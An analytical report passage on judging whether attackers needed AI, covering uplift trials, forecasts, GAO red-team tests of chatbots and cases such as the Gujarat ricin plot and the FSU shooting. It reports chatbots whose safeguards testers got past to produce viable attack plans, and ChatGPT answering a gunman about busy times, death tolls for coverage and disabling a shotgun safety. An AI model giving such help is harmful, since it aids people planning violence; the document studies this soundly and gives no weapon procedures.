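Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (RR) is 0.79, which makes 1 − 1/RR negative, so the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 0. The upper bound is capped at 1, because 0.934/0.052 is about 18. We therefore can't infer from this result whether someone who succeeded with AI had needed it. All four might have succeeded anyway, or all four might have depended on AI while it misled others who would have succeeded without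 it.

The trial also can't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

One of the core tasks, keeping a culture of human cells alive, was easier, and its results are more informative.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio | Probability of necessity |
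|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, all participants | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0% to 100% |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 20% to 65% |
| Cell culture, those who completed the study | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 22% to 47% |

In the last row, 51 of 64 people succeeded with AI, and 40 of another 64 succeeded without it. The lower bound is 1 − 40/51, or 22%. The upper bound is 24/51, or 47%, because only 24 of the 64 people without AI failed. Taken at face value, these bounds mean that a person who completed the study and succeeded with AI would probably have succeeded without it.

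But counting only people who completed the study weakens the randomisation. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but different kinds of people may have dropped out of each. If AI kept struggling volunteers from giving up, for example, the AI group would have ended up with more of them. This could happen even if the same number of people finished in each group. The estimates are also imprecise. Among those who completed the study, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.02 to 1.63, which would put the lower bound anywhere from 2% to 38%.

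Small effects on single tasks can compound, because an attacker has to complete all of them. Suppose an attack has three independent steps and AI makes success at each 1.25 times as likely. The risk ratio for the whole attack would be 1.25³, or about 1.95, and the lower bound would rise from 20% for one step to 49% for all three. This pattern didn't appear in the trial's core workflow, but nine successes in total were too few to show much.

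Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate implies a lower bound of 30% on the probability of necessity, but the interval allows a lower bound anywhere from 0% to 62%. These figures apply only to the models of mid-2025.

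AI may have had more effect on speed. Volunteers with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial counted anyone who would have succeeded in the ninth week as a failure, so its results bear more directly on whether an attack would have happened by a certain date than on whether it would ever have happened.

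Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The length of an attacker's chat logs is therefore poor evidence that he needed the AI's help.

#### Novices taking tests

AI made a much larger difference on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked people without biology training difficult questions and gave them up to 13 hours for some tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the participants averaged 0.277 with AI and 0.051 with the internet alone. Experts without AI averaged 0.222.

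If each score were a success rate, the risk ratio would be 5.4 and the probability of necessity at least 82%. That probability would apply to a correct answer on this test, not to an attack. Participants picked out the true statements from a list, whereas an attacker has to recognise the problem, describe it, carry out the advice by hand and then complete every other step. Volunteers in the laboratory trial used similar models and gained far less from them.

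The written tests also had a weaker design. Ten people without science backgrounds took them over two months, alternating between questions with AI and questions without it. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's answers with and without AI, but it assigns the conditions in a fixed order instead of at random. It still can't show how the same person would have answered the same question with and without AI, because someone who has worked through a question with AI can't come to it fresh.

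Zhang and colleagues report a headline figure of 4.16 for how many times as accurate people with AI were across all the tasks, but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is about 3.4. Putting 4.16 into the formula would give a lower bound of 76% instead of about 71%, and the error grows when success is more common.

The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, for which participants received the key scientific paper. Those without AI averaged 0.582 and those with it 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants who had the paper didn't need to do the searching that AI would have helped with. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. If they are right, an attacker who already has the right document may need AI much less, unless, like the man in the invented case, he can't understand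 the document.

### What forecasts imply

Forecasters can estimate how much AI changes the risk of a real epidemic, which no trial can measure. Suppose they put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% without a certain AI capability and 1.5% with it. The risk ratio is 5, so the lower bound is

1 − 0.3/1.5 = 80%.

If such an epidemic occurred, there would be about an 80% chance that it depended on that capability, assuming the forecast was right and AI prevented none of the epidemics that would otherwise have occurred. But AI could well prevent some, for instance by helping laboratories avoid accidents or detect outbreaks sooner.

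The forecast also has to isolate the effect of AI. By the time AI reaches the capability, DNA synthesis may be cheaper and more people may have laboratory training. If the forecasters' 1.5% includes the effects of those changes, some of the increase has other causes. The lower bound is also sensitive to the risk estimate. It would be 50% if the true risk with AI were 0.6%, and 25% if it were 0.4%.

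In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast the results of the laboratory trial. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast success rates for the core tasks were 12% without AI and 27% with it, which would imply a probability of necessity of at least 56%. Both forecasts were much too high, and the predicted gap between participants with and without AI didn't appear.

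Before the trial, forecasters could at least read about the models and volunteers involved, but predicting epidemics means guessing how many people want to cause one, how many would try and how AI would change their chances. An investigator could reasonably use an epidemic forecast to choose a starting probability, but should also try several others and let evidence about the actual attacker override them.

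### Tests without a control group

Many tests of dangerous AI assistance check only whether a chatbot will provide it. In spring 2026, for example, GAO testers posed as malicious users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that each chatbot was tested once. Two tests concerned a bomb and two an attack on the electricity grid, so none was biological or chemical. The testers got past all four chatbots' safeguards and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO called the resulting plans largely viable.

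The result is good evidence that the safeguards failed. It doesn't show that anyone would need a chatbot to produce such a plan. If we treat all four tests as successes, the success rate with AI is 100%, and both of Tian and Pearl's bounds reduce to the same expression:

PN = 1 − p₀

The probability of necessity then depends entirely on p₀, the rate at which the same testers would have succeeded without AI, which GAO didn't measure. The probability is 0% if they could always have produced an equally good plan with a search engine, and 100% if they never could have.

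Anthropic raised this objection, questioning whether the tests showed any advantage over internet searches. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. GAO wanted to learn how people could misuse commercial chatbots, which doesn't require a control group.

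It is also unclear how much of each plan came from AI. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the testers combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that GAO's report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. A control group with the same experience and sources, but no chatbot, would have helped answer that complaint. Such a comparison would have needed many more than four tests, and GAO accepted that its own were too few for statistical significance.

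Safety benchmarks such as the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark have the same limitation. They measure how a model responds to requests connected with terrorism, but they have no comparison group attempting the same tasks without the model. The altered Meta model's very low score on a counter-terrorism safety test showed that its safeguards were gone, not that its answers would help anyone. A person using it might get a detailed answer that was wrong, or one that he could have found in a library. Investigators can use low scores on such a test to identify which models would have answered an attacker's question, and so which substitutes he had.

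### How attackers differ from volunteers

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions.

A trial may make AI seem more necessary than it is, because its control group has less help than a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging, and let volunteers read online forums but not post questions. Volunteers also couldn't study the tasks at home and had to stop after eight weeks. An attacker without AI could take a course, keep trying for two years or, if willing to take the risk, ask an expert.

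Trials also leave out much of an attack. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, whereas an attacker must obtain both without attracting attention and then deliver the agent. AI may help more with planning those steps than with handling cells.

The 2025 results may understate how much newer models could help an attacker. Novices using 2025 models averaged 0.277 on the virology test, while Mythos 5.1 alone scored 0.58 on an updated version. People may also have become better at using chatbots. In the laboratory trial, the volunteers with AI had only four hours of general training, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work for the AI to examine. A determined attacker in late 2026 might get much more out of a model than they did, though the virology score doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to the laboratory.

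How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the attacker's training. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors. Someone with a biology degree needs less help than a complete beginner, but might still gain more from AI by catching more of its errors. A trial of beginners can't show which of these effects is larger.

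Attackers also choose whether to use AI, and that choice may be informative. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented drug. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, so the probability that a death depended on the drug appears to be as low as 12.5%. Among 2,000 other patients, half choose to take the drug. Two of the users and 28 of the non-users die.

The trial's death rate of 1.4% without the drug implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. The trial alone couldn't show this because it assigned the drug to patients who would never have chosen it.

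People who turn to a chatbot while planning an attack may likewise be the ones who can't manage without it, or capable people who use chatbots for everything. To make the same correction, investigators would need to know how many would-be attackers used AI, how many didn't, and how many in each group succeeded. Biological attacks are too rare to provide those figures, and many failed attempts are never discovered.

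A trial could still use people who more closely resemble a particular attacker. For a patient in an unusual position, Tian and Pearl recommend a trial on people in the same position. For the man in the invented case, researchers would recruit people without scientific training, let them work on a harmless chemical procedure, and wait until some had failed at one step for months. They would then give a chatbot to a randomly chosen half of those who had failed. If 80% of the people with the chatbot got past the step within six weeks, against 30% of those without it, the probability of necessity for someone who succeeded with AI would be between 62.5% and 87.5%. That range would apply only to getting past the step within six weeks, and investigators would still have to judge whether the man would have gone on to attack.

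## What have investigators found in cases where attackers used AI?

Police have found signs of AI use in several alleged poisonings and in many terrorist plots and shootings. No published record is as informative as the one in the invented case, where a chat log and a dated notebook showed what the man could do before and after he got his answer. The real case closest to a biological or chemical mass-casualty attack is an alleged ricin plot that police in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped in November 2025, before anyone was hurt.

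### The alleged ricin plot in Gujarat

On 7 November 2025, after a tip-off, Gujarat's Anti-Terrorism Squad stopped a car between Ahmedabad and Mehsana and arrested Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed, a 35-year-old doctor from Hyderabad. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that officers found three pistols, 30 cartridges and about four litres of castor oil, which comes from the same seeds as ricin. Data on his phone led them to two younger men, Azad Suleman Sheikh and Mohammad Suhail Khan, whom police accuse of collecting weapons and scouting possible targets, including two markets.

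Saiyed has a medical degree from China. According to Hindustan Times' *Ahmed Mohiyuddin Saiyed*, he failed the exam he needed to practise in India, gave online consultations and ran a food outlet. Police say he had set up a laboratory at home and was two stages away from producing ricin. An official told ThePrint that investigators did not yet know how pure his material was or how he planned to use it. But the official said "their process seemed to be perfect".

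Police also allege that a human adviser directed him through the messaging app Telegram. They link the adviser, known as Abu Khadija, to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat ATS foils Hyderabad doctor's bio-terror plot disguised as business trip* reports that chats recovered from the suspects' phones contained detailed instructions, sent from Pakistan, for preparing ricin.

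Saiyed's lawyer disputes this. He told The Indian Express, in *From invisible life to national probe*, that an unknown person had lured Saiyed into the castor-oil business with a promise of money, that nobody in their online conversations told him to extract ricin, and that he had none. The phone chats are therefore relevant to AI's role as well as to Saiyed's guilt. If they contain the instructions, Saiyed had expert help that did not come from a chatbot. Otherwise, investigators would have to explain where he learned the process, and ChatGPT would become a more plausible source.

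#### The reported use of ChatGPT

The most specific account of AI use is in WaterISAC's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India*, a digest that the company Indago Technologies compiled from Indian press reports. According to the digest, Saiyed followed detailed instructions from his handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. His browser and ChatGPT histories reportedly showed these searches.

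The Indago digest is weak evidence. Indago's software generated the text, staff changed only the formatting, and the digest advises readers to verify critical details independently. It cites several news articles for the claim about ChatGPT, but they all appeared within days of the arrests and may depend on the same police briefing. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) also discusses the plot, but it draws on the digest and so doesn't independently corroborate it.

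Even if the claim is true, it describes a narrow use of AI. People can usually find out where to buy a chemical with a search engine, and Saiyed was reportedly using search engines too. The digest doesn't quote any of his questions or ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT may have refused to answer some of the questions.

#### The charges

The National Investigation Agency (NIA), which handles terrorism cases for India's central government, took over the case in January 2026 and charged the three men on 5 May. The NIA alleges that they planned to poison people in public places with ricin, and that Saiyed's handler had promised to make him the head of Islamic State in South Asia. Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026), a detailed account of the agency's statement, also describes the home laboratory and the other two men's work, but doesn't mention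 AI.

Two other reports of the charges, News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Bioterror conspiracy case*, don't mention ChatGPT either. But these reports summarise a press statement, and the full charges may be much longer. The same agency's charges over a car bombing in Delhi, filed nine days later, ran to 7,500 pages and did mention ChatGPT. Prosecutors also have little need to explain where Saiyed learned a technique if they can show that he was using it to prepare an attack. The omission is therefore only slight evidence that ChatGPT's role was minor.

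In August 2026 a special court in Ahmedabad refused Saiyed bail. According to Chavda (2026) in *અમદાવાદ*, the judge reasoned that a professional doctor must know how dangerous ricin is. The prosecutor said Saiyed had met his handler on Telegram in 2025 and sent him a video pledging loyalty. AI does not appear in this account either. The court had not ruled on Saiyed's guilt, and in May officials said they were still analysing the digital evidence.

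#### Did the plot depend on AI?

Since there was no attack, we can only ask whether Saiyed needed AI for the progress he had allegedly made. Without ChatGPT, or without any AI model at all, he would apparently still have had search engines and his handler's instructions. His group's literature also often discusses ricin, according to ThePrint, and the Islamic State supporter in Cologne had made the poison in 2018 without a capable chatbot.

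The judge inferred from his medical degree that he knew ricin was dangerous, which is a reasonable inference about any doctor. But doctors don't ordinarily learn how to extract toxins in their training, so the degree is a poor reason to conclude that he could have managed without advice.

On the public evidence, Saiyed probably didn't need AI for what he allegedly achieved. The handler's reported instructions covered the main task, and search engines could have done most of what Saiyed reportedly asked ChatGPT to do. The full chat history could change that conclusion, for instance if it showed that ChatGPT helped him complete a step the handler couldn't explain.

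Alexe takes the plot as evidence that it is hard to turn an interest in toxins into a usable capability. That may be right in general, but this case is weak evidence for it because the police interrupted Saiyed's work. If he really was two stages from the end, he might have finished in a few weeks. He might also have failed at one of those stages, or been unable to deliver the poison to anyone.

### Other alleged poisonings

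In September 2026, Pakistan's National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency arrested a 17-year-old boy whom it accuses of trying to poison his father. Evidence of AI use led investigators to him. The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance* reports that the FBI passed on the email address and several IP addresses of a Claude user who had been researching lethal substances, and that Pakistani investigators used these to trace the boy.

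According to the police report, the boy put methanol, a toxic alcohol, in his father's food. When that failed, he allegedly asked Claude about abrin, a plant toxin. Police seized his phone and several chemicals from his home and were still questioning him in late September.

Officials have given two accounts of how he came to use methanol. In a statement, the agency linked his plan to the television series *Breaking Bad* and said he had asked various chatbots how to produce methanol. Its director said the boy was interested in chemistry, wanted to make biodiesel from methanol, and later asked an AI model what methanol would do to a human body. A chatbot might have helped him obtain the poison in the first account, while in the second he was already interested in methanol for another purpose and asked only about its effects.

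The physical evidence fits the second account better. The police report describes the methanol as laboratory-grade, and the boy allegedly got his chemicals from Australia and Islamabad, so he probably bought the methanol instead of making it. If so, a chatbot's instructions for producing it made no difference. Its answers about methanol's effects on the body might have given him the idea of using it as a poison, but he could easily have learned elsewhere that methanol is poisonous.

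The father survived, but AI could still have been necessary to the attempt to kill him. To judge that, investigators would need Claude's answers as well as the boy's questions, and the published account describes only the questions. If the answers were wrong or left out something the boy needed to know, they might help explain why the attempt failed.

A note could help settle a similar question in *Gates v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit over a wife's alleged plan to poison her husband. Hindustan Times reports that James Gates became suspicious when he found a note listing substances and planned doses, some labelled "lethal". He alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife draw up a detailed plan. Investigators could test that claim by comparing the note's date and wording with the chats.

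There may be a further case in Mumbai. Prahaar's *Poison Capsule Case* (2026), a Marathi newspaper report from June, describes a man suspected of distributing poisonous capsules who allegedly asked an AI system questions he should not have asked. Distributing poison is closer to a mass-casualty attack than a plot against one relative is. But his questions alone don't establish what he learned, or whether he already had the capsules when he asked.

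### The Florida State University shooting

Investigators and journalists have a much fuller record of AI use in a conventional attack. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded others at the Florida State University (FSU) student union. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there, with murder and attempted murder, and he has pleaded not guilty. The local prosecutor's office gave his ChatGPT history to the Florida Phoenix, a news site.

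WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* reports more than 13,000 messages since March 2024, while Mother Jones reports more than 6,600. The larger figure probably includes ChatGPT's replies, since 6,600 messages from Ikner would make 13,200 in total if ChatGPT answered each one.

The Mother Jones reporter read all of Ikner's prompts, and ChatGPT's replies where they seemed relevant. This is a practical way to look for signs of intent in a chat history long enough to fill about ten books. But to work out what the chatbot contributed, investigators need to read the replies, which make up most of the text, as carefully as the prompts.

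#### Timing

In the nearly three hours before the shooting, Ikner asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings. He also asked when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT's answer included weekday lunchtimes, typically from 11.30 a.m. to 1.30 p.m., and the shooting began at about 11.56 a.m.

The match is fairly weak evidence that he followed ChatGPT's answer. Suppose that without ChatGPT he would have attacked at a random time between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. He would have had a 25% chance of choosing a time within that two-hour period, so the match could multiply the odds that he followed the answer by at most four. But a student at the university would probably know that the union was busy at lunchtime. If there was an 80% chance that he would have chosen lunchtime anyway, the factor would be at most 1.25. He also asked the question late in the morning, when the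 busy period was about to begin or had already begun.

ChatGPT apparently didn't suggest the target either. At about 9.30, after ChatGPT gave him the number of deaths that usually brings a shooting national coverage, Ikner asked about a shooting with three or more victims at FSU. He therefore had the university in mind well before he asked when the student union was busiest.

#### Weapons

Ikner had already uploaded photographs of a pistol and shotgun shells when he asked about them, so he didn't need ChatGPT to choose or find them. ChatGPT's agreement that the pistol had no safety button may have reassured him, but he had just told ChatGPT that himself.

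About three minutes before the shooting, the gunman asked his last question, which was how to turn off the safety on his shotgun, and ChatGPT told him. But Mother Jones reports that the shotgun failed and that he used the pistol instead. Based on the published evidence, nobody died because of ChatGPT's answer about the shotgun.

But if the shotgun had worked, the answer might have been necessary to several deaths, particularly as he had only minutes to find the information elsewhere. A safety regulator would therefore want to know about it. An investigator asked what caused these two deaths has to exclude the answer or explain how it contributed.

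#### Motive

If ChatGPT made a difference, it more likely influenced Ikner's decision to attack than helped him technically. According to WLRN, he had been telling it about suicidal feelings since late March 2024, the month the published chat history begins. About a year before the shooting, he asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, "was right". ChatGPT told him such an attack was never acceptable, and he replied that political violence could be justified.

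His despair and his interest in violence therefore appear near the start of the history. We have no earlier records, so we can't tell where they came from, but we see no sign in these early exchanges that ChatGPT introduced them. ChatGPT repeatedly recommended crisis hotlines and other support. A month before the shooting, it also answered his questions about crashing a vehicle into a petrol pump and about the death tolls of earlier massacres.

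Of ChatGPT's answers, those about publicity are the most likely to have encouraged Ikner. It told him that three or more deaths was often the unofficial threshold for national coverage, and that a shooting with at least three victims at FSU would almost certainly get it. If Ikner wanted attention, he might have seen this as a reason to go ahead, or to try to kill more people. He had taken in the first answer, because he asked a follow-up question a minute later.

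This doesn't show that he would not have attacked without ChatGPT. He asked because he was already interested in how people would react, and he could have looked up coverage of earlier shootings instead. An interview might reveal how much the answers mattered to him, although a defendant facing the death penalty has a reason to blame the chatbot. On the published evidence, he probably didn't need ChatGPT to choose the time or use the weapons, but its effect on his decision to attack is unresolved.

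#### The attorney general and OpenAI

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". OpenAI denied the allegations and said it had a zero-tolerance policy on the use of its tools to assist violence. It also said it had learned of the shooting, then identified an account it believed was Ikner's and shared the information with the police.

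The two sides are mostly not arguing about whether the shooting would have happened without ChatGPT. Uthmeier compares the chatbot to a human accomplice, who can be guilty of helping with a murder that would have happened anyway. OpenAI's policy sets out what the company forbids, and its cooperation with the police came after the deaths, so neither is evidence of whether ChatGPT contributed to the shooting. OpenAI's best argument on causation would be that Ikner already had the guns, knew the campus and was thinking about violence, and that the practical information was easy to find.

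Uthmeier could also argue that OpenAI contributed to the attack by failing to warn the police about Ikner. Mother Jones reports that the company has not said whether its safety system flagged his account. If it had, and OpenAI had warned the police, they might have stopped him, even if none of ChatGPT's answers had helped him. The baseline for that claim is a world in which the company reports the user, not one in which the chatbot refuses his questions. To assess the claim, investigators would need to know what OpenAI's staff could have seen before the attack and how the police would have responded.

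### The Red Fort bombing

On 10 November 2025, three days after Saiyed's arrest, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. ETV Bharat's *Red Fort Blast Case* (2026) gives the death toll as 15. Gujarat police found no evidence of a link between the two cases.

According to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), the NIA's charges in this case allege that one of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, used ChatGPT to research explosive rockets and tested such devices in forests. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, described the case as "an early, lethal example of AI used as an operational assistant in terrorism".

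The word "lethal" may be too strong. The explosion came from a car bomb, and the agency identifies another man, Umar un Nabi, as the suicide bomber. Wani's alleged technical work was on drones and rockets. ChatGPT's answers contributed to the 15 deaths only if Wani or the others used what he had learned about explosives to build the car bomb. He had also been watching YouTube for the same purpose, so even a link between his research and the bomb would not show which source he had relied on.

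Investigators would have to establish who built the car bomb and what that person already knew. Wani's degree in political science might suggest that he needed technical help, but he was allegedly part of a group, and other members could have had technical skills.

### Counts of AI-assisted plots

Tech Against Terrorism lists 30 cases of AI-assisted terrorism, with a combined death toll of more than 70. One is the Red Fort bombing, which killed at least a dozen people, although the alleged AI research concerned a different weapon. If the total includes those deaths, it is the number of people who died in attacks with some connection to AI, not an estimate of how many would have lived without AI.

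The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published a narrower study in October 2026. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* covers plots in Europe and North America in which extremists used generative AI to help prepare violence, and leaves aside the more common use of AI to produce or spread propaganda. Its introduction counts "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025, then describes an analysis of twelve. The figures are compatible because eleven is a minimum, but "about a dozen plots" is the safest description of the sample.

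In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that AI may have played a part in the planning, without saying what it did. ICCT describes AI as already "facilitating" terrorism and quickly becoming a key feature of it. Both statements could be true even if every plotter had an adequate substitute for AI.

A list of plots that used AI has the same limitation as GAO's chatbot tests, because it includes no plots without AI for comparison. If 3 of 12 plots with AI led to an attack, and 25 of 100 plots without it did too, AI might have made no difference. If only 5 of the 100 plots without AI led to an attack, plotters with AI would have been five times as likely to succeed, though perhaps because more capable people adopted AI sooner.

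Publicly known cases also probably over-represent people who used hosted chatbots and did little to hide it. Police learned of the Pakistani boy through information about his Claude account, and investigators would have been much less likely to find him if he had used a model on his own computer.

Interviews can reach some AI users whom the police never charge. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria. They said the group used AI a lot, including to make its explosive devices more powerful. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, some recalled that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich found that its use of AI "remains conventional". She regards this as a warning that terrorists might seek AI help with chemical and biological weapons.

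One of the stories she collected shows that attackers can follow AI advice and do badly. A faction of the group used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. A log of those conversations would have shown a terrorist group getting tactical help from an AI model, but not the results of the training.

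### The individual cases compared

The table includes only cases with an identified suspect. The last column gives the strongest conclusion the public evidence supports, and several entries could change if investigators released the conversations.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | Other help available | Was AI necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged ricin plot, Gujarat, 2025 | Press reports about a ChatGPT history; no published chats | A handler's alleged instructions, search engines, extremist literature | Not shown, and probably not for the progress he allegedly made |
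| Alleged attempt to poison a father, Pakistan, 2026 | FBI information about questions to Claude | An existing interest in chemistry; chemicals from suppliers | Probably not for obtaining the methanol; unclear for the decision to use it |
| *Gates v. OpenAI*, 2026 | The husband's allegations | Unknown | Unresolved |
| Poisonous capsules, Mumbai, 2026 | A newspaper report of questions to AI | Unknown | Unresolved |
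| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | More than 13,000 messages | His own guns, knowledge of the campus | Probably not for timing or weapons; unresolved for the decision to attack |
| Red Fort bombing, Delhi, 2025 | The NIA's charges | YouTube, other members of the group | Not shown; the reported research concerned rockets, and the attackers used a car bomb |

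## Who could make a credible finding, and by what standard?

In the known cases, including the alleged ricin plot in Gujarat and the Florida State University shooting, no official body appears to have published a finding on whether the attacker needed AI. Several kinds of body could investigate this after a biological or chemical attack, but none has the specific job of doing so.

| Body | What it has to decide | Evidence it can compel | What it can publish |
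|---|---|---|---|
| Police and prosecutors | Whether a person or company committed a crime | Devices and company records, with a warrant or subpoena | Charges and trial evidence |
| Intelligence agencies | What the government needs to know | Some company data; they also collect in secret | Usually a declassified summary |
| Civil courts | Whether a defendant is liable to a claimant | Documents and testimony | Judgments, and evidence that is not under seal |
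| AI regulators | Whether a company met its legal duties | Incident reports; in the EU, also documents and access to models | In California and New York, anonymised totals |
| The AI company | Nothing, unless a law requires a report | None beyond its own records | What it chooses, within privacy law |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | Whether someone used a chemical or biological weapon | None; it needs the host country's consent | A report to UN members |
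| OPCW | Whether someone used a chemical weapon and, in Syria, who | Inspections under the chemical weapons treaty | Reports, sometimes with a confidential version for governments |

### Criminal cases

The police have the best access to evidence, because they can seize the attacker's phone and get a warrant for his chats. But a murder prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant killed the victims and meant to. A chatbot's help is no defence, so a jury could convict the man in the invented case without considering whether he could have carried out the attack without it. Some weapons offences don't require an attack. US federal law, for example, makes it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, however the defendant learned to make it.

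If the attacker pleads guilty, the chat log may never come before a court. His lawyer might bring up the chatbot at sentencing, but the prosecutor could answer that the attacker chose to kill, which is true whether or not he needed help. If the attacker dies, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did, there is no trial.

A company can also be the suspect. In April, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI aided and abetted the Florida State University shooting. Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026) reports that prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies and internal training materials on threats of harm. These could show what OpenAI knew about dangerous users and how it told staff to respond, but they would provide almost no evidence of what the gunman would have done without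 ChatGPT.

That may not matter to the prosecutors, because an accomplice's help doesn't have to be necessary to the crime. But an accomplice generally has to intend the crime to succeed, which is probably harder to prove against a company. According to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026), Uthmeier said in September that his office was examining the chatbot's design, what "intentionality" there was and how much executives knew.

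He has also extended the investigation to the killings of two University of South Florida students. Thubron (2026) recounts in *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* that the suspect allegedly asked ChatGPT what would happen if someone put a person in a garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. ChatGPT reportedly replied that this sounded dangerous. Information about hiding a body would probably not be necessary for a killing, unless the killer went ahead because he expected to get away with it.

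The investigation was still open in September, when Uthmeier promised more subpoenas, according to Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). No charges against OpenAI had been reported. Uthmeier also proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that legislators are unlikely to consider them before their regular session in March.

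Florida is suing OpenAI in a separate civil case. In late September it asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, bar the company from developing new models without independent safety mechanisms, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). A judge could rule on that request by considering future danger, without deciding whether the 2025 shooting depended on ChatGPT.

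### Civil cases

Victims' lawsuits are more likely to produce a finding on causation, because people who sue for negligence usually have to show that the defendant's carelessness caused their injury. But as of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on causation in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings.

OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss both groups of suits. Weichel (2026) reports dozens of such motions in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. In one of the Florida cases, the company argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Curley (2026) in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In others, it argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Field (2026)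 in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. After the victims amended some of their claims, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

If a judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty to the victims, the case will end without a finding on causation. Denying a motion to dismiss wouldn't produce one either, because American judges ordinarily assume at that stage that the facts in the complaint are true. The claimants would still have to prove those facts, and many cases settle first, as the one over the *Hit Man* manual did.

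The courts have already made more evidence available. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs, which were to be unsealed on 8 December, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI had opposed the release by citing the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies can disclose of their users' messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, so a better argument could still succeed in another case.

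The judge allowed some redactions, including "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). These redactions may matter little in the Tumbler Ridge suits, where the judge called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems a central issue. They would matter much more after a chemical or biological attack, because a court would have to withhold the passages that outside scientists need to judge whether an answer solved the attacker's problem.

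### Intelligence agencies and international investigators

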